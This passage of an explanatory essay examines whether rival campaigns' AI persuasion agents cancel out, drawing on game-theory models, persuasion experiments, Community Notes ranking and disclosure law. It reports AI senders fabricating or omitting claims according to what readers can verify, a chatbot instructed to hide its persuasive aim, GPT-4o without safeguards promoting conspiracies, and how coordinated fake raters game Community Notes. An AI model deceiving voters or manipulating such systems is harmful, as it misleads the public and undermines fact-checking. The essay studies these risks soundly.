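differ from u(a, y) by at most ε, whatever Alice does and whatever the facts are. The theorem then guarantees that in every equilibrium Alice does at most 2ε worse than she would with a single AI system that shared her goals exactly. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 would cost her at most 0.1. Alice doesn't need to know the weights.

This version assumes that an honest system could tell Alice enough to identify her best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption, in which Alice tries out all the systems and then uses only the best one.

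In a test of whether the condition is realistic, 100 differently prompted versions of a language model judged ethical scenarios and rated films. The best weighted mixture of versions had about 52% less error than the best single version on ethics and about 71% less on films. But most of the versions were imperfect attempts at the same goal, so they are a fair stand-in for competing chatbots but a poor one for rival campaigns.

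### Whether two opposed campaigns meet the condition

Two campaigns that care only about winning don't meet the theorem's condition. Suppose a voter gets 1 for choosing the better candidate and 0 for choosing the worse one, while each campaign gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Any mixture of the campaigns' payoffs depends only on who wins, not on who is better. For a given winner, the voter's payoff could be 0 or 1, and any single number is at least ½ away from one of them. So ε is at least ½, and the theorem guarantees only that the voter will do at most 1 worse than ideal, which is true of any outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

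A slight concern for the voter changes the result, because the voter is then never wrong in equilibrium. Suppose each campaign gets 1 for winning, plus a small amount s if the voter chooses the better candidate. The two payoffs add up to 1 + 2s when the voter is right and 1 when the voter is wrong. Suppose also that there is an equilibrium in which the voter is sometimes wrong. If either campaign switched to telling the whole truth, the voter would always be right, and the outcome would be the same whichever campaign switched. The combined payoff would rise, so at least one campaign would gain by switching, which cannot happen in an equilibrium. The argument works for any s above zero but fails at zero, where the combined payoff is always 1.

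It is hard to say whether real campaigns have any such concern. Many campaign workers sincerely believe that their candidate is better, but they would also have to mind losing a little less if the evidence showed that they were wrong. An agent whose operator rewards it only for votes has an s of zero.

The result can also fail when the campaigns share interests. If both raise more money when voters are angry, one campaign's gain from that anger isn't the other's loss. Each might then refuse to switch to the truth because the truth would calm voters down.

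Voters can still learn the truth when this condition fails. The prosecutor and defender in the earlier example revealed the truth even though they cared only about winning. But that result depended on each lawyer being able to design any test and fit it to the other's. Ravindran and Cui (2020) studied purely opposed persuaders who run independent tests, and found that they reveal everything if their payoffs satisfy a technical condition. Collina and colleagues point out that this normally requires the reader to have a different best action for every possible state of the world. A voter with two candidates and hundreds of relevant facts has far too few choices to meet that requirement.

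Each side must also respond to the other. Collina and colleagues describe a trial in which the lawyers care a little about the right verdict, so that their payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. Two thirds of the defendants are guilty, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defender uses a test that makes half of the guilty look the same as the innocent. After hearing both lawyers, the judge gets two thirds of the verdicts right, the same as with no evidence.

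Two rival campaigns that use AI agents to text voters privately could easily end up unable to correct each other's claims. Neither campaign can see what the other's agent tells a particular voter unless the voter passes it on.

### Readers who miss things

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the reader can process everything without effort. They say their results need this assumption because it prevents one side from drowning out the other with useless messages. In their model, an advocate can add to what the reader knows but can't reduce it.

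The contest model predicts a large number of easily produced messages, which would violate this assumption. Suppose the prosecutor in the trial uses the test that flags 60 people, and the defender has a report that clears the 30 innocent ones. If the prosecutor files so many documents that the judge finds the report in only one case out of ten, and the judge infers nothing from not finding it, 27 innocent people are convicted instead of none.

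The analysis by Collina and colleagues has the same difficulty in another form. It requires Alice to draw the right conclusion from everything the systems tell her, and the providers to find an equilibrium of a very complex game. A voter who glances at two texts on a bus does far less reasoning than Alice. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised and want future work to rely less on implausible feats of computation.

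### Evidence that costs money to show or little to fake

Disclosing real evidence can be burdensome, since it may require sorting or redacting documents or revealing something useful to a competitor. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, found that when disclosure is burdensome, adding a second advocate can leave the reader worse off, even if the two advocates have opposed interests.

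Suppose a campaign has evidence that would make a voter 60% confident in its candidate, while silence would leave the voter at 50%. Showing the evidence takes resources, so the campaign will do it only for a gain of at least ten points. Now suppose a rival also has evidence. The first campaign thinks 60% is the right figure, so it expects the rival's evidence to move a voter who is at 50% closer to 60% on average, perhaps to 55%. Disclosure would then gain the campaign only five points, so it withholds its evidence. The rival reasons in the same way. The voter has two sources instead of one but learns less from each, and can end up less informed overall.

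A penalty for hiding evidence reverses this. A campaign that hides bad news is now trying to keep voters more confident than they should be, and it expects its rival's evidence to reduce that confidence. This makes hiding less attractive, so each side discloses more when the other does, and an extra advocate always helps. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. Campaigns face few comparable duties about the claims they make to voters.

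In the models so far, campaigns could hide evidence but not invent it. Emons and Fluet (2009) modelled an arbiter who hears from two parties that can spend resources to distort evidence. Each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone, so competition still helps, but some distortion remains. Vaccari (2021) studied two fully informed opponents who must spend more resources to tell bigger lies. In some equilibria the reader can learn the whole truth, but only by holding implausible beliefs about why an opponent would say something unexpected. Under more plausible beliefs, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which the reader learns only part of the truth.

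AI probably makes this worse, because it reduces the work of producing a convincing fake much more than the work of a real investigation. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI senders made claims in simulated job applications, insurance cases and used-car listings, and an AI reader could check only some of them. The senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on what the reader could verify. Each game had only one sender, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rival would have exposed the false claims. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as readers, though, so a persuasive model may not be good at helping voters judge persuasion.

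### Campaigns that keep changing their tests

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the judge knows which tests each lawyer ran. A lawyer may withhold a bad result, but the judge treats the silence as bad news, as voters did with the attendance scores. The judge can't do this if the tests are secret. Suppose a test incriminates an innocent person 5% of the time. A prosecutor who secretly runs it 20 times on an innocent defendant, with independent errors, has a 64% chance of getting at least one incriminating result to show the judge.

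Collina and colleagues similarly assume that providers are bound by their conversation rules. Their reason is that a model's weights are expensive to train and stay fixed after release. They accept that the assumption will become less realistic as agents change more over time. It already looks doubtful for advocacy agents, since an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight. An agent that keeps testing messages and dropping the ones that fail is also running something like the prosecutor's secret tests.

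If campaigns can change their approach freely and voters cannot check their claims, campaign messages are what economists call cheap talk, which proves nothing because false claims are as easy to make as true ones. Two campaigns that care only about winning would then each recommend their own candidate whatever the facts were, and a sensible voter would learn nothing from either.

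## The view that rival campaigns cancel out and change little

People who expect rival campaigns to change little may mean that voters are too hard to persuade, or that both campaigns persuade people about equally in opposite directions. The vote comes out the same either way, but the prisoner's dilemma remains only if the effects offset each other, because a side that stopped alone would then lose votes. If the agents persuade nobody, both sides can switch them off and lose nothing, at least once they realise that voters are resistant.

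A study that compared elections with more and less total advertising would find no effect whether the ads failed to persuade anyone or the two sides' ads cancelled out. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the difference between the two sides' efforts, or randomly vary one side's contact with voters while keeping the other side's the same.

### Why most messages move few people

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already free and abundant before language models, and the average internet user consumed very few of them. Most of the audience was a small, very active group of people who distrusted institutions or were strong partisans, and they could already find as much misinformation as they wanted. Generative AI makes text cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give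 people more time to read, and reaching them still costs more than writing the text.

They add that reliable outlets can use the same tools. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* later made a similar case about voting. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

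This argument applies better to beliefs than to attention. If people can read only so much, extra messages that persuade nobody may still crowd out the ones worth reading, as in Van Zandt's model of congestion. Simon, Altay and Mercier also relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and they set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea of chatbots that form relationships with people at scale and then mislead them. Campaigns in 2026 were already holding tens of thousands of text conversations, though mostly under their own names.

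The best historical evidence concerns human campaigners. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, nine of which they ran themselves with a canvassing organisation. The table gives the average effects they found in the earlier studies, in percentage points, with the range of values that fit the data.

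| Type of contest and timing | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **General election, contact in the last two months** | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| **General election, earlier contact, immediate survey** | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| **General election, earlier contact, later survey** | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| **Primary** | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| **Ballot measure** | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The estimate in the top row amounts to about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Their own canvassing experiments also found an average effect of zero, even though campaign workers spoke with voters at their doors.

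Kalla and Broockman argue that by late autumn most voters know each candidate's party and have heard both sides' arguments in the news, so a leaflet or a visit adds little. They cite the political scientist James Druckman, who found that hearing both sides of a debate limits and often eliminates the effect of stressing one consideration over another. Competition may therefore help explain why late messages fail. But rival campaigns did not cancel each other out in these experiments, because the experimenters chose at random which individuals to contact, and a rival could not have aimed its reply at only those people. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the contacts themselves had no average effect. Too many earlier visits do not explain the result either, since few voters had received another one.

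Their results support this view less well for other kinds of election. Campaigns did persuade people on ballot measures, which carry no party label. The estimate for primaries is larger but much less certain. Paxton and Cornyn were competing in a primary, where Republican voters couldn't choose by party.

Kalla and Broockman also found an exception in general elections, where campaigns had some success when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and they spent heavily on finding the voters who would mind. The canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the race to identify these voters, then concentrated on them. Only campaigns with considerable money and skill could do this in 2016. An AI agent that tests messages on thousands of people every day might make it routine, in which case the zero effect found in campaigns before AI is a poor guide to the effect of future ones.

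### Voters in conversation with AI

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on AI and candidate choice, published in Nature in December 2025. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, which randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes of conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. In the experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

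Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the shift, perhaps 1.3 of the 3.9 points, remained weeks later. The effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that canvassers who talked to voters in person moved nobody. Part of the explanation may be the number of facts a chatbot can produce in six minutes. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can feel four points warmer towards a candidate and still vote against them. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the chatbot experiments did not measure voting and that the participants were volunteers. Still, the sizes of the shifts follow the pattern that Kalla and Broockman would expect. The shifts were smallest for two of the most familiar politicians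 in America, and have been larger when chatbots argued about policies rather than candidates.

### From a paid conversation to a crowded feed

Participants in these studies had agreed to talk and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Each heard one advocate without interruption, then answered questions immediately. A voter on a social platform, by contrast, sees a few lines from an agent among unrelated posts and a reply from the other side, and can scroll past all of it.

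That format probably makes the agents less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

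Getting people to start talking may matter more than either result. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the Nature study, calls getting them to start a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In the texting campaigns of 2026, about one recipient in a hundred replied. If each person who replied moved 3.9 points and nobody else moved, the average shift across the list would be 0.04 points. People who start may continue. The paid participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had to complete only two turns but averaged seven, over nine minutes.

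*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. This supports the sceptics' view that the typical message changes little, since hardly anyone sees it. But it also gives reason to doubt that rival campaigns will offset each other, because two campaigns with identical agents cancel out only if the same people hear from both. One clip that spreads widely is enough to give one side an advantage.

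A persuasion campaign may run for a long time even if its effects are short-lived. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) set out to test, for partisan media, the accepted view that the effect of one exposure fades quickly while the effects of repeated exposures add up. Suppose a conversation moves a voter 3.9 points and two thirds of that disappears within a month. If the effects added up, monthly conversations would eventually hold the voter between about 2 and 6 points above the starting position. The campaign would have to keep talking to the voter to keep its gain, and its rival would have to do the same to reverse it.

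Rival campaigns can leave average opinion unchanged and still make voters more or less divided. Suppose half the voters rate a candidate at 80 and half at 20. If each side's agents talk to the other side's supporters and move them four points, the ratings become 76 and 24. If the agents talk to their own supporters instead, the ratings might become 84 and 16. The average stays at 50 in both cases, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 60 points to 52 in the first and grows to 68 in the second. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots moved opponents towards the candidate they argued for and also strengthened supporters' existing views. Supporters seem more likely than opponents to answer a campaign's text, so real campaigns may be more likely to widen the gap.

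### When the same person hears both sides

A direct test of whether rival campaigns cancel out would have AI agents for two rival candidates try to persuade the same voters, while other voters heard from one agent or none. No published experiment appears to have done this for candidates or policies, but two studies have done something similar with factual questions.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued to some of them that the theory was true, and their belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and their belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level.

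The opposing argument more than cancelled the original one, but it had two advantages that a rival campaign does not have. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and they always presented the opposing argument last.

In another of their experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards shifted participants by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and 12.1 points when it argued against it. But it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when arguing against the theory, compared with 7% when arguing for it. Two campaigns can have similar average effects and still leave many individuals far from their original views.

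In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

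Participants changed their answers less often with two debaters (24% to 28% of sessions) than with one adviser (35% to 38%), as the cancelling view predicts, though the difference was statistically clear only in the mainstream group. But the changes they did make with two debaters raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy slipped from 61% to 60% with one adviser.

When participants in the mainstream group began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, they gave up the right answer about 60% of the time. With two opposing debaters, they gave it up only about 13% of the time, and when they began with the wrong answer, they switched to the right one about 43% of the time. If opposing debaters merely cancelled each other out, the last two figures would both be close to zero.

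Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources, made them take turns and used questions with known answers, in sessions of about 11 minutes. The question of who should be senator has no known correct answer, and voters rarely spend 11 minutes on one claim. The study is good evidence that a present, attentive opponent limits what a misleading agent can do. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when two agents text the same person on different days.

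Rival campaigns also need similarly able persuaders to cancel each other out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, so a campaign that relies on talented volunteers may not offset one that uses AI agents. Differences between AI systems seem to matter less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with ten times the computing power is about 1.6 points more persuasive.

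### Exaggeration that fools nobody

If voters know that both campaigns exaggerate and correct for it perfectly, neither campaign misleads anyone, but both may still have to exaggerate. Economists call this signal jamming, and the standard example is Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers. Employers judge a manager's ability from results, which depend on both ability and effort. Early in a career, the manager works extra hard to look more able. Employers expect this and allow for it, so the extra effort doesn't improve the manager's reputation, but easing off would damage it.

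In an invented election example, a candidate's record deserves a rating of 60 out of 100. Voters see only the campaign's account of it. Each point on the voters' rating is worth $2,000 to the campaign, and exaggerating by e points costs $100 · e², because bigger exaggerations take more work to make convincing. One more point of exaggeration costs about $200 · e, so the campaign stops where

200 · e = 2,000

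which gives e = 10. The campaign describes a record worth 70 and spends $10,000 on the exaggeration. Voters expect ten points of exaggeration, subtract them and arrive at the correct rating of 60.

If the campaign told the truth, voters would still subtract ten points and rate the candidate at 50. The campaign would save $10,000 but lose $20,000 worth of reputation. A rival in the same position makes the same calculation. Both would be better off if neither exaggerated and voters knew it, but neither campaign can bring that about alone.

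Cheaper exaggeration increases the waste. If AI halves the cost to $50 · e², each campaign exaggerates by 20 points and spends $20,000, and voters still end up at 60. In the basic contest model, by contrast, a lower price per message leaves total spending unchanged. The increase here depends on how quickly costs rise with the size of the exaggeration, but the example shows that voters may face more inflated claims even when no campaign can fool them.

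The argument that voters discount campaign claims assumes they know exactly how much to subtract. Suppose two candidates both deserve a rating of 60, but one campaign exaggerates by 10 points and the other by 20. If voters can't tell which campaign has the better tools and subtract 15 from both, they rate the candidates at 55 and 65. Honest speakers do worst, because voters also subtract 15 from a volunteer's accurate rating of 60, leaving 45. Discounting protects voters from exaggeration, but it also makes accurate statements less believable, which hurts people who never ran an AI agent.

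Real audiences seem to discount campaign messages less than the model assumes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about policies on which AI had proved persuasive before. All learned that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and nearly all knew they were talking to an AI. They still moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position. Adding a prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference. But when the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

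Some of the movement may have been reasonable, since the chatbot was instructed to argue with facts and evidence. Even so, people who had read its instructions discounted its arguments much more than people who knew only that a campaign was behind it. Disclosing the instructions also made participants more willing to support penalties for the campaign, so a rule requiring this disclosure would give campaigns two reasons to hold back. In the invented election, if disclosure halved the value of each point of exaggeration, each campaign would exaggerate half as much and spend a quarter as much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notices, and that a campaign could misreport its instructions unless somebody checks them.

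Rival campaigns can also neutralise each other by attacking the opposing agent instead of answering its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by explaining what academic economists agree on. People were less willing to accept the corrections when they thought ChatGPT was politically biased. Two campaigns that spend months calling each other's agents liars could therefore make both ineffective, but they could also make people less willing to accept expert consensus from those agents.

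Some effects of rival campaigns add up rather than cancel out. According to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Russian influence operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. Jackson interviewed two Clemson University researchers who had followed fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. If one campaign pushes people to discuss a rail line and its rival pushes back, opinion on the line may not change, but both campaigns will have drawn attention to it and away from whatever the public would otherwise have discussed.

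## The view that the rules of the space decide the outcome

The same AI agent might behave differently on two platforms. If a platform promotes whatever gets the most replies, a campaign's agent does best by provoking people. If it promotes only messages that readers from both camps approve, the agent does best with a sourced claim in neutral language. People who think the rules decide the outcome expect rival campaigns to do damage in some spaces and good in others, even when the agents, budgets and audience are identical.

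### Two ways to change the contest

In the contest model, two equal campaigns each spend rV/4, where V is the value of winning and r measures how strongly message volume affects the result. A platform can make messages more expensive or lower r. The table shows the effect of each change in the earlier example, where V is $1,000,000 and there are one million voters.

| | Price per message | r | Each campaign spends | Each campaign sends | Messages per voter |
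|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0.1 cent | 1 | $250,000 | 250 million | 500 |
| **Higher price** | 1 cent | 1 | $250,000 | 25 million | 50 |
| **Volume less decisive** | 0.1 cent | 0.2 | $50,000 | 50 million | 100 |
| **Both changes** | 1 cent | 0.2 | $50,000 | 5 million | 10 |

A higher price per message cuts volume but not spending, because winning is worth as much as before. Lowering r, which sets how strongly message volume affects the odds of winning, cuts both. At r = 0.2, a campaign that doubles its messages improves its odds against its rival by only about 15%, so extra messages stop being worth their cost at a much lower volume.

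*From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for any number of equal rivals, which implies that lowering r also reduces total spending in a crowded debate. At r = 0.2, ten groups competing for one prize together spend 18% of its value, compared with 90% at r = 1.

People who aren't campaigning would also have to pay a price per post. At 1 cent a post, someone who posts ten times a day would pay about $36 a year, which might silence more ordinary users than campaigns. Lowering r charges nobody, but the platform then has to decide what people see by something other than volume.

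### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking promotes content approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters with different outlooks find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out how the scoring works. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

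μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the average rating across all raters and notes.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be.
- iₙ is how helpful raters in general find this note.
- fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. X normally shows a note only if iₙ is above 0.40. The software estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that the resulting scale closely matches political ideology.

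In an invented example, raters on the right are at +0.5, raters on the left are at −0.5, and μ and iᵤ add up to 0.4. A note attacking a left-wing senator gets a rating of 1 from everyone on the right and 0 from everyone on the left. The software would predict a rating of 0.5 from someone in the middle, so iₙ is 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1, and X doesn't show the note.

If ten thousand more people on the right rate the note helpful, iₙ stays at about 0.1, because the formula already predicts that people on the right will like it. In a simple majority vote, those ten thousand ratings could have been enough for the note to appear. But if the writer rewords the note so that the left's average rating rises to 0.8, the expected rating in the middle rises to 0.9, iₙ rises to 0.5, and the note appears.

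A campaign therefore gains very little from one-sided volume, as if r were close to zero. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early support is sharply one-sided, even if most of their ratings are favourable.

Most Community Notes never appear. X was showing 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes in the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that this kind of system often fails on divisive topics, because people with opposing views have to agree that a post is misleading. Rival campaigns would mostly fight over those topics. Notes that do appear are often late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most posts are past their peak.

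### What happened when AI began writing notes

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Members of the public can build these writers, but human volunteers still decide which notes appear. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that by November the most prolific contributor was an AI bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes. The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

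X's own AI writer was responsible for much of this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that this system wrote 52% of the notes shown in June. The number of notes shown per day had risen by 86% since AI writers arrived.

Raters have mostly liked the AI notes. The R Street Institute counted 31,464 of them from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. Part of the gap probably arises because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post.

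Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its notes with human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources and less likely to call the notes biased. They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

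X nevertheless showed only 13.07% of these AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. The penalty in the scoring formula affects notes with few ratings most. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18).

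X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit, based on how raters respond. The writer's score is the number of its notes that were shown minus the number rejected, divided by the total, excluding notes that few people rated. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. An operator who submits many notes that only one side likes soon loses most of this allowance.

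X's AI note writer drafts several notes, submits those most likely to win approval and deletes notes that are doing badly. This is good evidence that rules can change what AI agents write. On a feed that rewards replies, the same kind of optimisation could make an agent more provocative. But the note writer has no fixed position to defend, unlike an automated advocacy agent.

A campaign's note writer could follow every rule and still correct only its opponents' posts. Bridging scores each note separately, so it wouldn't penalize this selectiveness. If both campaigns did the same, readers would see errors on both sides corrected, as people who believe in competing advocates would hope. If only one did, readers would get an accurate but lopsided picture. The R Street Institute warns that a few anonymous, high-volume operators could introduce this kind of slant.

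### Attempts to game the system

Under bridging, a campaign gains little from extra messages but could gain a lot from fake raters. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that a coordinated group could make its accounts appear to hold opposing views and then have them all support the same note. In simulations with real rating data, fewer than ten such ratings were enough to push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. The simulations tested the core formula without X's other safeguards.

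X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings from volunteers it asked to rate the note. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if each note's sample were 1% of the volunteers, manipulating a note would take about 100 times as many accounts.

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because a campaign only has to take away one side's support. Indicator found that five accounts worked together during the 2024 British election to protect posts from the Conservative Party and its candidates. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they targeted, and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the visible notes on 84 posts then disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and some of those notes might have lost support anyway.

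Truong and colleagues ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters, some of whom voted against any note they thought was helpful. Once these bad raters made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm stopped showing any helpful notes. It identifies unreliable raters by comparing them with the consensus, and by that point the bad raters had shifted the consensus. Making up 12% of all raters on X would take an enormous operation, but making up 12% of the people who rate one note would not.

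Two rival campaigns could each use this tactic to protect their own posts. Neither would gain an advantage, but false claims from both would go uncorrected.

### Identity checks, labels and monitoring

Schroeder and colleagues propose a long list of other remedies. Several would work by making messages more expensive or volume less decisive.

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person, ideally without revealing who that person is. If each person could have only one credential, a limit on posts per account would become much more effective, because an operator with 10,000 personas would need 10,000 people. Phone checks are a much weaker barrier. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a phone-verified account costs about $3 a month to keep.

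Schroeder and colleagues don't think proof of personhood is enough. Millions of people have no formal identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. A campaign could also pay real people for the use of their verified accounts. Dissidents would have particular reason to fear an identity system their government could inspect.

They instead prioritise regulating the companies that sell manipulation at very low prices, from fake followers to whole influence campaigns. *The New Influence War*, a summary of their article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, calls this potentially one of the most effective measures. In the contest model, such regulation would raise the price of each message, which would reduce the number of messages but not the amount spent. It would do little about a campaign that runs its own agents on freely available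 models.

Provenance labels, which record where content came from, restrict speech much less. Schroeder and colleagues want watermarks on AI output and cryptographic proof of origin. But labels help only if people treat labelled content differently, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment a prominent AI label made no real difference to persuasion. Operators of open models can also leave out the watermark, and readers may then wrongly assume that unlabelled text came from a person.

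Monitoring can catch operators who don't label anything. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated accounts continuously and to test their detectors against simulated swarms before each election. An AI Influence Observatory would combine warnings from platforms, AI companies and civil society, and keep a public database of confirmed operations. But real movements also coordinate, and thousands of union members who post the same slogan after a strike vote could look much like a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want independent audits and an explicit democratic mandate for the detectors.

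Control of the observatory would also be contentious. The accepted manuscript of their article proposes UN backing and a board that includes delegates from member states, some of which run influence campaigns. The Harvard summary of the published article instead describes a "distributed" observatory, which might be harder for any one government to capture.

Readers could also use their own software. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would run on a person's device, flag posts that probably came from a swarm and let the person hide them. A more capable assistant could condense 250 messages from each campaign into one summary of each side's case. Sending more messages would then gain a campaign almost nothing with that reader, so r would fall without the platform changing its ranking.

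An AI assistant that screens posts for its user would protect only people who install it, and campaigns would start writing messages to influence the assistant. Its mistakes would also matter more than a single reader's. If a popular assistant wrongly flagged a real person as a bot, that person could lose thousands of readers at once.

### Disclosure laws in December 2026

In the EU, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect, though they have extra time to do this for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI.

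The Act also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore avoid labelling its agents' posts by having staff approve each one. The agents could then post only as fast as staff could review, which might help readers more than the label would.

Since October 2025, separate EU rules have required paid political advertisements to identify their sponsors. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Campaigns there can still use unpaid posts, so the rules may have pushed some towards the kind of messaging where personas are hardest to spot.

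In the US, most of the rules come from the states. North Dakota and California have first-message rules for campaign texts, and since 2019 California has also banned using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to influence their votes. More than half the states restrict deceptive AI content in elections or require labels on it. In 2025, however, a federal judge struck down two of California's laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Disclosure is still patchy, and most of the AI advertisements on the Wesleyan Media Project's September list had no disclaimer, although the law did not require one in every case.

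### Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Campaigns could also agree not to use agents. By the figures in the earlier two-campaign table, a party that breaks the agreement gains $250,000 once. If its rival responds by using agents in every later election, the party loses $250,000 each time.

A party does better by keeping the agreement if each election matters to it at least half as much as the one before. Two parties that expect to compete for decades could easily meet that condition. Paxton and Cornyn were competing in a single primary, so they had much less reason to think about future contests. Each side must also be able to tell when the other is cheating, which is difficult if the agents pose as ordinary people.

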